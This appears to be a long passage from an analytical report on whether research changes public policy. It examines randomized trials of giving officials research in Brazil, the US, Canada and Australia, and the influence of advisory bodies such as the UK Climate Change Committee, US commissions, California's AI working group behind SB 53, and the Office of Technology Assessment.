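The main objection to this view is that it can explain almost any outcome, so a funder who accepted all its explanations could never discover that a program had failed. If a law resembles a paper, supporters of the view can credit the paper. If no such law exists, they can say the paper's influence has yet to arrive, and if the author gets a government job, they can say the research worked by that route instead.

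Coincidence makes the problem worse. Suppose researchers have published 200 proposals, and each has a 2 percent chance of resembling part of a new executive order by accident. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one match is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98 percent. These numbers are invented, but with so many proposals, a match found afterwards is weak evidence of influence. The evidence is stronger if the idea is unusual, such as a specific number like 10^26, or if records show how it reached the people who wrote the rule.

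A better test would begin before the outcome is known. Researchers could list 100 current proposals from AI governance papers and 100 comparable ones with little research behind them, such as ideas from legislators or campaign groups. After a period set in advance, perhaps ten years, readers who did not know where each proposal came from would compare it with new laws, rules and company policies. If the researched proposals were adopted no more often than the others, that would be strong evidence against the idea that research gradually shapes policy.

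Testing Dafoe's claim about people requires a different comparison. Research fellowships usually rank their applicants, and those just above and just below the cutoff should be similar on average. A fellowship program could follow both groups for ten years and record how many went on to advise or make decisions about AI. If the rejected applicants did just as well, the program was selecting people who would have succeeded anyway. A clear difference would show that the fellowship helped people get influential jobs, but finding out whether they made better decisions in those jobs would take another study.

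For compute thresholds, the missing evidence may already exist in government files. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can start requesting Biden administration records in January 2030, five years after the president left office, although some material stays closed for longer. Drafts and emails about the 2023 order could show who first suggested 10^26 and whether they were drawing on a paper.

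## Does giving officials research change what they do?

If officials don't use research because it never reaches them, giving it to them should change what they do. Researchers have tested this by giving research to randomly chosen officials and comparing them with officials who did not get it. The random choice rules out the possibility that the officials who received it were already more interested in research.

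Trials that give officials research can help test the explanations for low uptake, because each explanation predicts a different result. If the problem is that research doesn't reach officials, giving it to them should be enough. If interests determine decisions, research should change little when somebody powerful stands to lose. If governments cannot absorb research, officials should change their minds while their offices carry on as before. If research influences policy slowly, a trial lasting a year or two should find changes in how officials talk before changes in what they do. The trials reveal less about whether researchers study the right questions, because the experimenters picked research that officials could use.

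### Brazilian mayors and a reminder letter

The trial that comes closest to a real decision took place in Brazil, where mayors have wide powers and can usually carry out an idea they like. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with the National Confederation of Municipalities, which holds a convention for newly elected mayors every four years. Their sample was the 1,818 mayors at the 2016 convention who ran municipalities of 5,000 to 100,000 people. They invited a random 881 of them to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue.

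At the session, a Brazilian instructor presented studies of letters that remind people to pay their taxes. In Peru, for example, a simple letter had raised compliance by 10 percent, and a letter adding that most people pay on time had raised it by 20 percent. The mayors saw a template and took home a printed brief. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which group each municipality was in phoned officials to ask whether their municipality sent reminders. They reached at least one official in 81 percent of the municipalities.

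In the group without invitations, 31.7 percent of municipalities used reminders. Attending the session raised the rate by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points. The estimate was almost the same when the researchers used only the answers of finance staff, who had less reason than the mayors to give the answers the researchers wanted.

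The 10-point figure applies to mayors who attended, and only 37.9 percent of the invited mayors did. Hjort and colleagues could not simply compare those mayors with everybody else. They were more likely to be young and to have a degree, and might have governed differently anyway. So the researchers compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, and scaled up the difference to allow for the mayors who stayed away:

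effect of attending = effect of an invitation ÷ share of invited mayors who attended

The effect of an invitation was about 3.9 points (10.3 × 0.379). If the confederation invited 1,000 mayors, about 379 would come and about 39 more municipalities would use reminders, which is 10.3 percent of the mayors who came and 3.9 percent of those invited. The calculation assumes that an invitation had no effect on mayors who ignored it. This is probably close to the truth, although the researchers later emailed these mayors a link to the brief and a few may have read it.

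The larger number better reflects how the information affects officials who hear it. An organization planning a campaign can't make officials turn up, so it should use the smaller number.

Lack of information therefore held back some municipalities, but not most. If the mayors who attended would otherwise have used reminder letters at the same rate as the uninvited group, only about 42 percent of their municipalities used them afterwards, even though the letters were cheap and were expected to bring in money.

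It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the research itself. Some mayors may just have learned that reminder letters exist, though a third of municipalities already used them. If the session had made mayors think harder about tax collection in general, they should also have adopted other measures, but the researchers found no increase in financial incentives for paying on time. More than a year later, mayors and finance staff in the invited group had more accurate beliefs about how well the letters work. But Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a plain recommendation from the same people, with no studies behind it, might have worked as well.

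### What officials do with a finding

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues measured how much officials want research and how far it changes their minds. At conferences in 2017 and 2018, 764 officials from 579 municipalities, about half of them mayors, answered questions about early childhood development programs. Each official first guessed how much such a program would raise test scores in their own municipality. They could then buy the result of a study from Jamaica, Colombia, Michigan or the United States as a whole, knowing only where the study took place and how many children took part.

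The researchers gave each official 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. Officials were willing to give up 45 tickets on average for one research result, and 99 percent offered at least some. The researchers valued the 45 tickets at about $36, based on how many tickets officials would trade for gift cards. This suggests real interest, although the tickets were free to the officials, who were not spending their municipality's budget.

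Most officials then received a study's result however much they had offered for it, so the researchers could measure how beliefs changed beyond the officials who had offered the most. On average, officials moved about a third of the way from their old belief to the study's result. An official who expected a gain of 0.4 (in the standard units for test scores) and then read that the study had found 0.1 would typically lower their estimate to about 0.3.

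The average conceals large differences between people:

- 43 percent moved part of the way toward the study's result.
- 28 percent did not move at all.
- 15 percent moved in the wrong direction.
- 13 percent moved beyond the result.

Some of this is an artifact of the tablet, which accepted answers only in steps of 0.1, so rounding could hide a small change or exaggerate it.

The officials paid about 9 percent more for large studies and gave them more weight, though less weight than statistical theory recommends. The Colombian study had about 11 times as many children as the Jamaican one, so in a simple statistical model it should have had about 11 times as much weight relative to an official's earlier belief. Officials gave it only 1.8 times as much. They did not discount results that contradicted their earlier beliefs, which is evidence against the idea that politicians accept only findings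 that suit them, at least on a subject where the parties have no fixed positions.

These officials wanted research and mostly learned from it, but changing an official's mind is only one step toward changing a policy. DellaVigna and colleagues found that American city departments dropped most of the successful messages they had tested themselves.

### Researchers on call for Congress

The Brazilian session was a single event. A team at Pennsylvania State University tested something closer to the lasting relationships that supporters of the missing-link view recommend. In its program, the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a go-between meets congressional staff to find out what they are working on and what they need to know, then matches their office with a team of researchers who can write briefs, testify or comment on a draft bill. The researchers are trained in how Congress works and in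 the rules on lobbying. In a pilot, ten offices made 79 requests for evidence, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*, so staff were willing to ask for research when somebody offered it.

*Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, by Crowley, Scott and colleagues, reports a randomized trial of the program that began in 2019. The trial covered 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers, and dealt with policy on children and families. Offices in the control group received publicly available research materials but no matching or meetings.

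Over the first six months, the share of offices that introduced at least one child and family bill with research language was 23 percent higher in the program group than in the control group. The 23 percent refers to offices, not bills. Only about 60 offices in the whole trial introduced such a bill. Assuming the two groups were equal in size, the program group had about six more of these offices than the control group if the 23 percent is a relative difference, or about 11 more if it means percentage points.

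A bill counted as having research language if it cited evidence or statistics, or if it called for a new study. If an office were drafting a bill to expand home visits for new parents, a researcher might persuade the staff to fund a type of visit that has worked in trials, or to add a line requiring an evaluation after three years. Both versions would count, but only the first would change what families get. Like a citation count, the measure also misses research that a bill does not mention, and it covers only the introduction of bills, not their passage.

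Two of the researchers argue that a bill's wording matters. In *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, they report that federal bills on behavioral health were more than three times as likely to become law if they explicitly referred to scientific evidence. But this is a correlation, and an experienced office with a large staff may be better at both citing evidence and getting bills passed, so adding citations to a weak bill might not help it.

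In surveys, congressional staff in the program rated research 7 percent higher as a way to understand issues (conceptual use) than the control group did. They did not rate it higher as a direct basis for policy (instrumental use) or as a way to justify a position. These results fit the view that research works slowly, and they offer little evidence of instrumental use.

The program also helped researchers keep up their contact with policymakers, which declined during the trial among those in the control group, who received standard training materials. A project in Texas has since adapted the model for state legislators. *Preparing public health researchers to interact with state-level legislators* evaluates the project's first step, training the researchers, so it does not show whether legislators acted differently.

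The Penn State team designed the program it was testing. Random assignment and the public record of bills limit how much this could bias the result, but a trial by an independent team would be more convincing.

### Fact sheets by email

Matching offices with researchers takes a lot of staff time. Email takes much less, and the same group tested it during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 3,034 state legislators on health committees to receive fact sheets and 1,016 to receive nothing. Over about a year, legislators in the first group got up to 75 emails, each from a named researcher they could reply to. The emails covered subjects including masks, drug overdoses and domestic violence.

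The researchers then counted the legislators' social media posts about COVID-19 that used any of about 200 research phrases. Legislators who got the emails wrote 24 percent more of these posts, with a plausible range of 4 to 48 percent. The effect was small in absolute terms, at an estimated 789 extra posts, or about one for every four legislators over 16 months. About 70 percent of all legislators wrote no such post.

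Legislators who received the emails also wrote 67 percent more posts that mentioned data and analysis than the control group did, and 28 percent more that used concepts from research, such as risk factors. They wrote 69 percent fewer posts about the need to produce or share new knowledge. The figure in the paper's abstract is 31 percent, but the ratio of 0.31 in its results means that the emailed group wrote about a third as many of these posts as the control group. Scott and colleagues suggest that legislators who already had plenty of research saw less need for more.

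Software counted the posts, and nobody checked whether they described the research correctly. A post that used a phrase such as "data shows" to support a false claim would still count. Legislators also use social media to present decisions to voters, so a change in their posts could be symbolic use of research, with no effect on how legislators vote.

Penn State's *Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* (2022) describes four further trials of fact sheets emailed to state legislators, their staff and federal staff, on subjects including COVID-19, police violence and domestic violence. Putting the legislator's name or district in the subject line, and writing to members of the relevant committee, most often increased engagement with the emails. How common a problem was in the legislator's state generally made no difference. The summary gives no effect sizes,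 and the trials measured attention to the emails, not what anyone did after reading them.

In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Adam Zelizer described an experiment he ran while working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature. He briefed about 75 legislators on 16 real bills, choosing at random who was briefed on which. Scott and colleagues cite a study, probably this one, in which legislators were 60 percent more likely to support a bill after a nonpartisan technical briefing on it. This is a large effect, but the briefings explained existing bills to legislators who already had a specific decision to make, which is different from presenting research in the hope that it will lead to a bill.

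### Brokers and training in health agencies

Two trials inside government health agencies had much weaker results. Both tested remedies that people often recommend for AI policy.

In *A randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of knowledge translation and exchange*, Dobbins, Hanna and colleagues (2009) tested knowledge brokers in 108 of Canada's 141 public health departments. Every province and territory required its departments to promote a healthy weight among children, and the departments had to decide how. The researchers assigned 36 departments to each of three groups. The first group got access to an online registry of research reviews. The second also got seven weekly emails, each linking to a relevant review with a short summary. The third got both, plus a knowledge broker who called or wrote at least once a month, offered to visit and ran workshops.

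The main outcome was how much staff said they had considered research in a recent decision, on a scale from one to seven. All three groups improved somewhat, with no significant difference between them. The researchers also counted how many of 11 well-supported measures, such as setting goals for individual children, each department was using.

| Group | Average number of measures at the start | Change by the end |
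|---|---|---|
| Registry only | 6.5 | −0.3 |
| Registry and emails | 5.5 | +1.4 |
| Registry, emails and broker | 6.5 | −0.5 |

Dobbins and colleagues conclude that short, targeted messages can work better than a broker, but there are two reasons for caution in the table. Departments in the email group started about one measure behind the others, so some of their gain may have been catching up. The broker group received the same emails but did not improve, so either the broker canceled out the emails' benefit or some of the email group's gain was chance. The researchers suggest that the broker's work on general skills may have diluted the message or slowed decisions.

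The trial is not a fair test of what an intensive relationship can do. One full-time broker served 30 English-speaking departments, which left less than two weeks for each over the year, and about 30 percent of the departments in the broker group took little or no part. The broker seemed to help most in departments that said they placed a low value on research, while in those that said they valued it highly, the emails helped and the broker did not. If this pattern is real, a broker is most useful to the agencies least likely to ask for one. But the pattern comes from subgroups of a small trial, and other trials would need to confirm it.

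*Increasing the capacity of policy agencies to use research findings* (Williamson, Barker and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial of SPIRIT, a program that tried to change whole organizations, in six health policy agencies in Sydney. Each agency got a year of activities adapted to its own goals, including staff workshops, sessions for leaders, meetings with researchers and emails from the chief executive on the value of research. The agencies started two at a time, in random order, so the researchers could compare those that had started with those still waiting.

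Of the staff who filled in feedback forms, 98 percent found the program's workshops interesting and 95 percent expected to use what they had learned. Staff confidence in their research skills rose by about 1.6 points on a 35-point scale, and agencies improved their systems for training staff and working with researchers. But the program did not significantly increase the use of research overall.

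The only clear increase was in using research to persuade other people. The odds that a staff member reported doing this were about five times as high after the program, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 17 times. This is close to symbolic use, since the people doing it may already have made up their minds. Williamson and colleagues find it encouraging that 18 of their 20 measures moved in the hoped-for direction, even though most of the changes were too small to rule out chance. But many of the measures came from the same staff survey, so the 18 results are not independent. With only six agencies, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

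SPIRIT received strong feedback, and the agencies gained skills and systems, but they did not clearly make more use of research in their decisions. This gives some support to the view that governments have trouble absorbing research.

### Stories and expertise on AI

At least one experiment has dealt with AI policy. In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, researchers and a leading AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 U.S. state legislative offices. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and others described the think tank's background. The researchers compared how the offices responded.

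*Setting the Agenda for AI*, a dissertation that draws on the experiment, reports that stories engaged legislators as well as technical information did. The researchers' own account, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (LSE, 2024), adds that legislators in both parties were as interested in ethical harms as in economic competitiveness.

Legislators did not need a technical argument to take an interest in a technical subject, which is useful to know when writing to them about AI. But if a story does as well as expert information, an organization with weak evidence and a good story can compete with researchers for legislators' attention on equal terms. The experiment does not show which kind of email would do more to influence a legislator deciding how to vote, when the details matter more.

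State bills are public, so researchers could check whether the emails led any offices to sponsor AI legislation, but an effect would be hard to detect even with so many offices. If the offices were split evenly among three kinds of email and about 5 percent of them sponsored an AI bill, a difference would need to be at least around two percentage points to be likely to stand out from chance. A single email would probably have a smaller effect.

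### From reminder letters to AI rules

The best evidence that research changes policy concerns reminder letters, a measure that was cheap, easy and in the mayor's own interest. Hjort and colleagues warn that research may not have the same effect on costlier or more politically sensitive policies. Most proposed AI rules differ from reminder letters in several ways that would probably make the effect smaller.

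A mayor can decide alone to send taxpayers reminder letters, but a legislator needs a majority to pass a bill. Suppose a briefing raises each member's chance of supporting an AI bill by 4 points, the same as the effect of inviting mayors in Brazil. In a chamber of 100 members, that adds four votes on average, which would pass a bill that had 48 votes but not one that had 35. Briefings are therefore most useful when a vote is close or when one official can decide alone.

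The mayors also heard only one side, since nobody had a reason to hold a competing session arguing against reminder letters. A congressional aide who reads a proposal for tracking exported AI chips will also hear the chip industry's objections. Some of the fact sheets covered contentious subjects such as police violence, but those trials measured only whether people engaged with the emails. The evidence that information changes policy therefore comes mostly from uncontested cases. People who think interests decide policy would also expect information to work in those cases, so the evidence can't show whether they are right about cases where companies object.

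AI researchers also have less evidence to present. The instructor in Brazil could tell mayors that letters typically raised compliance by about 12 percent, based on several randomized trials. No one has a comparable estimate of how much a licensing law would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Officials may react differently to an expert's judgment than to a measured result, and the Brazilian experiment tested only their response to measured results.

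Party politics could make AI rules even less like the policies in these trials. *How new issues become polarized*, which draws on a survey of 129 state legislators and on debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, starts from the observation that early AI policymaking in the United States looked bipartisan but may not stay that way. If the parties take fixed positions, legislators may no longer be as open to research on AI as the Brazilian officials were to studies of early childhood programs.

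The Brazilian result is more likely to apply to small decisions about AI that one office can make, such as adding a safety test to a standard contract or a paragraph to a state's guidance for schools. Even so, if a think tank invited all 50 state education departments to a session on one cheap, well-tested measure, and the invitations worked as well as they did in Brazil, only about two more states would adopt it.

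## Do advisers with a formal hold on government get more of their advice adopted?

The officials in those trials could ignore the research without having to tell anyone. Some advisers are harder to ignore. A law may require the government to answer them in public, or they may include sitting legislators, write their advice as draft law, or work for the person who will sign the bill. If officials ignore research because doing so has no consequences for them, these advisers should get more of their advice adopted than most.

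| Body | Main hold on government |
|---|---|
| UK Climate Change Committee (since 2008) | A legal right to a public reply |
| US Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2019–2021) | Sitting legislators as members, and draft bills |
| US National Security Commission on AI (2018–2021) | Draft bills |
| California's working group on advanced AI (2024–2025) | A request from the governor |
| US Office of Technology Assessment (1972–1995) | Legislators on its board |
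| Scientific panel under the EU AI Act | The power to issue alerts |

### Seven carbon budgets

Britain's Climate Change Committee is a small group of independent experts with its own staff. Parliament created it through the *Climate Change Act 2008*, which sets a target for the country's emissions in 2050. The target has been net zero since 2019. Ministers can change the target by order, but only after significant developments in climate science or in international law or policy.

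The committee's best-known job is to advise on carbon budgets, which are legal limits on Britain's total emissions over five years. The process has three steps:

1. The committee recommends a limit about 12 years before the period begins.
2. The government can choose a higher or lower figure, as ECIU's *Analysis* explains, but it then has to publish its reasons.
3. Both houses of Parliament vote on the result.

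Every year the committee also reports on progress and recommends policies. Section 37 of the Act (*Part 2 The Committee on Climate Change*) requires the minister in charge to lay a response to the committee's points before Parliament by October 15, but the minister does not have to agree with any of them.

Labour, coalition and Conservative governments have followed the committee's advice on the budgets almost completely. The first three budgets, set in 2009, followed the less demanding of two options the committee had offered, and the fourth, set in 2011, used the committee's figure. The government's guidance, *Carbon Budgets*, lists all seven and confirms that the last three matched the advice.

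The government followed the committee's advice slightly less closely than it appears. The committee wanted the fifth budget to count emissions from international shipping. The government left them out and used the figure the committee had given for that case, 1,725 million tonnes. It also allowed itself up to 55 million tonnes of carbon credits toward the third budget, although the committee had advised against using any, according to the Climate Change Committee's *CCC welcomes government backing for fifth carbon budget and continued ambition* (2016).

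The seventh budget was more contested. In February 2025 the committee advised a limit of 535 million tonnes for 2038 to 2042, which would put emissions about 87 percent below their 1990 level. Ministers accepted that figure on June 2, 2026, according to Hansard's *Tuesday 2nd June 2026* (2026). The House of Commons approved it three weeks later by 332 votes to 94, according to Argus Media's *UK to set in law GHG cuts of 87pc over 1990-2042* (2026). The sixth budget, in 2021, had gone through a small Commons committee without a full debate.

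The Act helps to explain this record because it makes the government set a budget by a deadline, whether or not it likes the advice. The government only has to decide on a number, and the committee supplies one. American city departments similarly adopted new wording for letters they were already sending. Approving a limit for 2040 also requires little of ministers. One official who had worked with the committee's advice said that setting the overall target was "a lot easier than agreeing to specific policies".

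### What happened to 700 policy recommendations

The same committee, with the same legal standing, has had far less success with policies. In *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies*, Dudley, Holmes and colleagues (2026) compared the 700 recommendations in the committee's progress reports from 2009 to 2020 with the government's written replies. They found replies to 592. The government accepted 23 percent, usually only in part.

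| Government's reply | Cutting emissions (484) | Adapting to climate change (108) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted at least in part | 22% | 27% |
| Non-committal | 32% | 24% |
| Rejected at least in part | 47% | 49% |

This count leaves out 108 recommendations. Dudley (2023) explains in *The UK Climate Change Committee, 2009 to 2020*, the doctoral thesis behind the study, that 27 of them repeated others word for word. The other 81 dealt with adaptation, on which ministers had no duty to reply before 2015, so their absence from the count does not mean the government simply ignored them.

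Only 12 of the 592 recommendations were fully accepted, which is 2 percent of all the recommendations and 9 percent of the accepted ones. Some summaries mix up these percentages. For example, CAST's *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), a briefing by members of the same team, gives the 2 percent as a share of the accepted recommendations.

Partial acceptance could mean very little. In 2013 the committee asked for support for poor households that heat their homes with electricity. The government agreed in general terms, but had already acted in response to a different review. Of the 226 rejected recommendations on cutting emissions, ministers refused only 17 outright, including a proposal to enforce the motorway speed limit more strictly. More often, they replied that existing policies already dealt with the matter, or wrote about something else. When the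 committee asked in 2019 for contingency plans in case low-carbon power projects fell through, the government replied with a page about existing subsidy schemes and progress at a nuclear plant.

The government accepted 43 percent of the committee's recommendations on cutting emissions between 2009 and 2011, but 18 percent between 2012 and 2020. In 2019 it accepted one of 48. Its duty to respond was the same throughout, so that duty cannot explain the fall. People who had worked for the committee told Dudley that its first years were a "honeymoon period", when ministers did not want to reject advice given under a new and popular law. The committee had also moved on from power stations to harder subjects, such as heating in buildings.

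The government sometimes acted later on advice it had first rejected or answered vaguely. The only recommendation it accepted in 2019 was to count international flights and shipping in the country's climate targets, and it said only that it was inclined to do so later. It included them in the sixth budget in 2021 and put the change into regulations in 2026. A study that stopped in 2020 would have recorded only a partial acceptance.

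Dudley and colleagues also looked for features that made acceptance more likely. Recommendations on cutting emissions did over four times better if they covered several sectors of the economy instead of one, but worse if they concerned buildings or set a target, such as a quantity or a date. Repeated recommendations on adaptation did nearly five times better than new ones.

The researchers advise other committees to be clear, direct and persistent. But their results on targets suggest that a committee could raise its acceptance rate by being vague. A minister can easily agree to "improve insulation" and do almost nothing. A request to insulate a stated number of homes by 2030 is harder to accept, but Parliament can check whether the government did it. The result on repetition is also hard to interpret, because a committee may repeat the proposals it thinks ministers are close to accepting.

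### How the committee marks the government

The Climate Change Committee's own count looks better. *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) assessed progress on the 43 priority recommendations the committee made to the UK government in 2025. The committee found good progress on eight, moderate progress on 13, insufficient progress on 17 and none on four, and thought it was too early to judge the remaining one.

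That makes 21 of 43, or 49 percent, with at least moderate progress. The committee counted what the government did, whatever its reasons, whereas Dudley and colleagues counted what it said in reply, so the figure does not show that ministers have become twice as receptive since 2020. "Moderate progress" also covers some slow responses. The committee had asked for rules to keep new homes off the gas grid from 2026, but the rules for England and Wales start in March 2027, with a further 12 months for builders to adjust.

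The government now follows one kind of advice more closely than the other. It has accepted every budget, but the committee judges that only about three-fifths of the emissions cuts needed for the sixth budget are covered by plans that are credible or carry only some risk. The government had also ended its main program for replacing fossil-fuel heating in public buildings, which the committee had asked it to make more comprehensive.

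### Why a public reply might still matter

When ministers have to reply in public, other people can use their replies against them. The UK Government now answers the recommendations one by one, in tables that show which department is responsible. An opposition legislator can pick out a weak answer and ask the minister about it.

*The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) examined every mention of the UK Committee on Climate Change in Parliament from 2008 to 2018. Politicians from all the major parties cited the committee's work, more often over time and on subjects beyond carbon budgets, such as spending on flood defenses. Most used it to hold the government to account or to argue for stronger policy. The paper found little sign that ministers used it mainly to justify decisions they had already made.

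This is good evidence that legislators used the committee's work, but weaker evidence that it changed policy, since a minister can hear a critical speech and not change course. Fankhauser had also been a member of the committee until 2016, and so had an interest in the answer. Dudley's 36 interviews with officials, committee staff and others suggest a more modest influence. The committee sometimes changed a decision directly, for example after extreme weather, and it slowly changed how officials thought. But support from affected groups, existing policy and the government's political priorities mattered more than any feature of the recommendations.

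The finding that politicians broadly supported the committee is also out of date. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if the party returned to power, as Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* explains. The Conservative Party's *Climate Change Act special Brief* (2025) calls the committee "unaccountable" and promises to abolish it. It also complains that legally binding targets expose ministers to the "constant threat of Judicial Review". The High Court ruled against the government's climate plans in 2022 and 2024. The party's complaint is evidence that the Act constrains ministers, since they would otherwise have little reason to escape it.

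For now the Act is in force and the Labour government supports it, but this government does not always want to follow the Climate Change Committee's advice either. It is reviewing the rule that makes carmakers sell a rising share of electric vehicles. On November 18, 2026, the committee warned in *Dual risk to climate targets and cost of living from weakening ZEV* that weakening the rule would probably cause Britain to miss its legal targets. The government expects to publish its review in early 2027.

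As a rough comparison, Denmark relied more on agreements between political parties than on a British-style law that sets targets and gives an independent body a role in them. ScienceBrief's *Independent expert advisory bodies facilitate ambitious climate policy responses* cites research suggesting that Denmark's climate council had little influence. Danish climate policy was ambitious anyway, so a country may not need a powerful adviser if its parties already agree.

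### Commissions that drafted their own bills

The US Congress set up two temporary commissions in 2018 through the same annual defense act. One of them, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, was to recommend how the country should defend itself against cyberattacks. Four of its 14 members were sitting legislators, including its co-chairs, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher, and others were senior officials from the executive branch. The commission reported in March 2020 and then published dozens of its recommendations as draft legislation.

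These members could help write the recommendations into law, because King sat on the Senate committee that writes the defense act, and Gallagher and another commissioner, Jim Langevin, sat on its counterpart in the House. The act that followed included about 25 of the recommendations. One created a national cyber director in the White House, a post that needed its own office and staff. Congress passed the act over President Trump's veto, which concerned other parts of the bill.

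This was a very short route from advice to law, because no staff member had to turn a paper into a clause or persuade a legislator to sponsor it. But it also makes adoption weaker evidence of the commission's influence. Legislators who serve on a commission and then vote for its proposals are partly taking their own advice, and some of them might have introduced similar bills without the commission.

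The *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025) from CSC 2.0, a successor project, rated about 35 percent of the original 82 recommendations as fully implemented, 34 percent as close to implementation and 17 percent as on track. The success rate could therefore be given as about 35, 69 or 86 percent, depending on which of these categories are counted.

The full implementation rate was higher the year before, at 48 percent, according to FDD, the think tank that hosts the project. If both figures refer to the same 82 recommendations, the number fully implemented fell from about 39 to about 29. CSC 2.0's *America's Cyber Resiliency in 2025* (2025) describes this as the first reversal since the counting began and says nearly a quarter of the fully implemented recommendations lost that status.

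Recommendations can lose ground this way because many of them asked agencies to do ongoing work, such as sharing warnings with companies, which takes staff and money every year. In 2025 the Trump administration made deep cuts to the federal cybersecurity agency, which the commission had wanted to strengthen. Legislators on a commission can get a recommendation written into law, but that does not protect the budgets of the people who carry it out.

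The project's leaders include people who ran the original commission, so they are evaluating their own work and had a reason to make the early figures look good. They may also have a reason to emphasize bad news now, since it helps them press Congress to act. Still, a group that wanted only to advertise its success would not have reported such a large fall.

None of the 15 members of the National Security Commission on AI was a sitting legislator. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, led the commission, which included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. Its final report, published in March 2021, included draft legislation that Congress could copy.

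Congress and the executive branch took up several of the commission's ideas. Lawmakers set up a task force to plan a national pool of computing power for AI researchers, and a pilot version of the pool began in 2024. The commission had also urged support for the chip industry, and Congress approved about $52 billion for it in 2022. But legislators had already introduced a bill for such subsidies in June 2020, nine months before the commission's final report.

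The commission's more expensive or unusual proposals did worse. It wanted federal spending on non-defense AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026, and actual spending never came close. It also proposed a national academy to train technologists for government, which Congress did not create. There appears to be no annual count of its adopted recommendations like the Solarium's, so it is unclear whether the Solarium, which had legislators as members, got a larger share of its advice adopted.

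The AI commission also had trouble with legitimacy. It initially met in private and resisted requests for its records. The Electronic Privacy Information Center sued, and a federal judge ruled that the commission had to release records and open its meetings. An advisory body with many industry leaders can draft practical laws, but outsiders will want to know what else those leaders asked for.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

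In California, the advisers' hold on government came from the governor, who had just vetoed one bill on advanced AI and could veto the next. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down, and would have let the state sue them if they failed. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, and announced that a group of experts would help the state develop a better approach.

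Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, led the group. They published a draft in March 2025 and a final report in June, but did not endorse a bill. Wiener had by then introduced SB 53, which at first covered only whistleblower protections and a public computing project. In July, about three weeks after the final report, he added rules on transparency and incident reporting and said they drew on the group's work. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto.

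The group's main recommendations can be compared with both bills.

| What the group recommended | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should disclose safety and security practices, tests, sources of training data and effects after release | Publish a safety plan, with some parts removed | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, but not the sources of training data |
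| Outsiders should evaluate models, with legal protection for good-faith researchers | Yearly independent audits | Large developers state how far they used outside evaluators; no audits or protection for researchers |
| Whistleblowers should have protection | Included | Included, mainly for employees who work on serious risks |
| Developers should report harmful incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
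| Thresholds should suit the purpose of the rule, and change as AI does | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | 10^26 operations, with more duties for companies that have over $500 million in revenue; yearly review |

SB 53 looks like a strong case of advice being adopted. It took up most of the group's recommendations within three months of the final report, and its opening section names the group, which is unusual for a statute.

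But the middle column shows that the group did not originate most of these ideas. The vetoed bill already required a published safety plan, whistleblower protection and incident reports. The second bill mostly dropped the provisions that the industry had fought hardest, including the duty of reasonable care and the shutdown requirement. Wiener did not need the group's advice to know that a bill without them had a better chance.

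Politics could therefore account for much of the outcome. The governor wanted a law that would not drive companies away, and he had chosen the people who led the group. Many large developers had already published safety policies, so a law requiring such policies required little new from them. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it. The law left out independent audits and legal protection for outside researchers, which also fits this explanation, because both would have given people outside the companies a right to examine their models. An earlier version of SB 53 had included audits starting in 2030, but Wiener removed them before the final vote.

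New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 without an expert group appointed by the governor, and a few days before California's group published its final report. So a legislature could write rules similar to California's SB 53 without such a group. However, Governor Hochul signed the act only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. If California's group helped make SB 53 acceptable, some of the group's influence also reached New York.

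The group most plausibly played a narrow role. After the veto, nobody outside the governor's office could be sure which parts of SB 1047 Newsom would accept. The group's report gave Wiener a list of measures that the governor's own advisers had approved, which made it awkward for Newsom to call them unscientific. The July amendments suggest that Wiener used the list, which would be instrumental use even though many of the measures were old. How much the report mattered depends on whether Newsom would have signed the same bill without it, and only a few people in Sacramento could say.

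A mandate from the governor who signs bills also has a weakness, because the governor can appoint experts to delay a decision and can choose people whose views are already known. The same arrangement under a governor with no interest in passing a law could have produced an equally careful report but no legislation.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to explain scientific and technical issues to legislators. The office had a strong formal tie to Congress through its board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, who approved its studies. By the time it closed in 1995, it had about 200 staff and had published some 750 reports.

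The office had a good reputation, and some of its work contributed to laws. Its 1983 review of research on lie detectors found little evidence that they worked for screening employees, and in 1988 Congress largely banned private employers from using them. The report was one of several influences, and labor unions and civil liberties groups also cared about the issue.

The office gave Congress options and their likely consequences, which helped both parties trust it but left legislators with no recommendation to accept or reject. Its studies often took well over a year, so some arrived after the debate had moved on. Few legislators outside its board depended on it for their weekly work.

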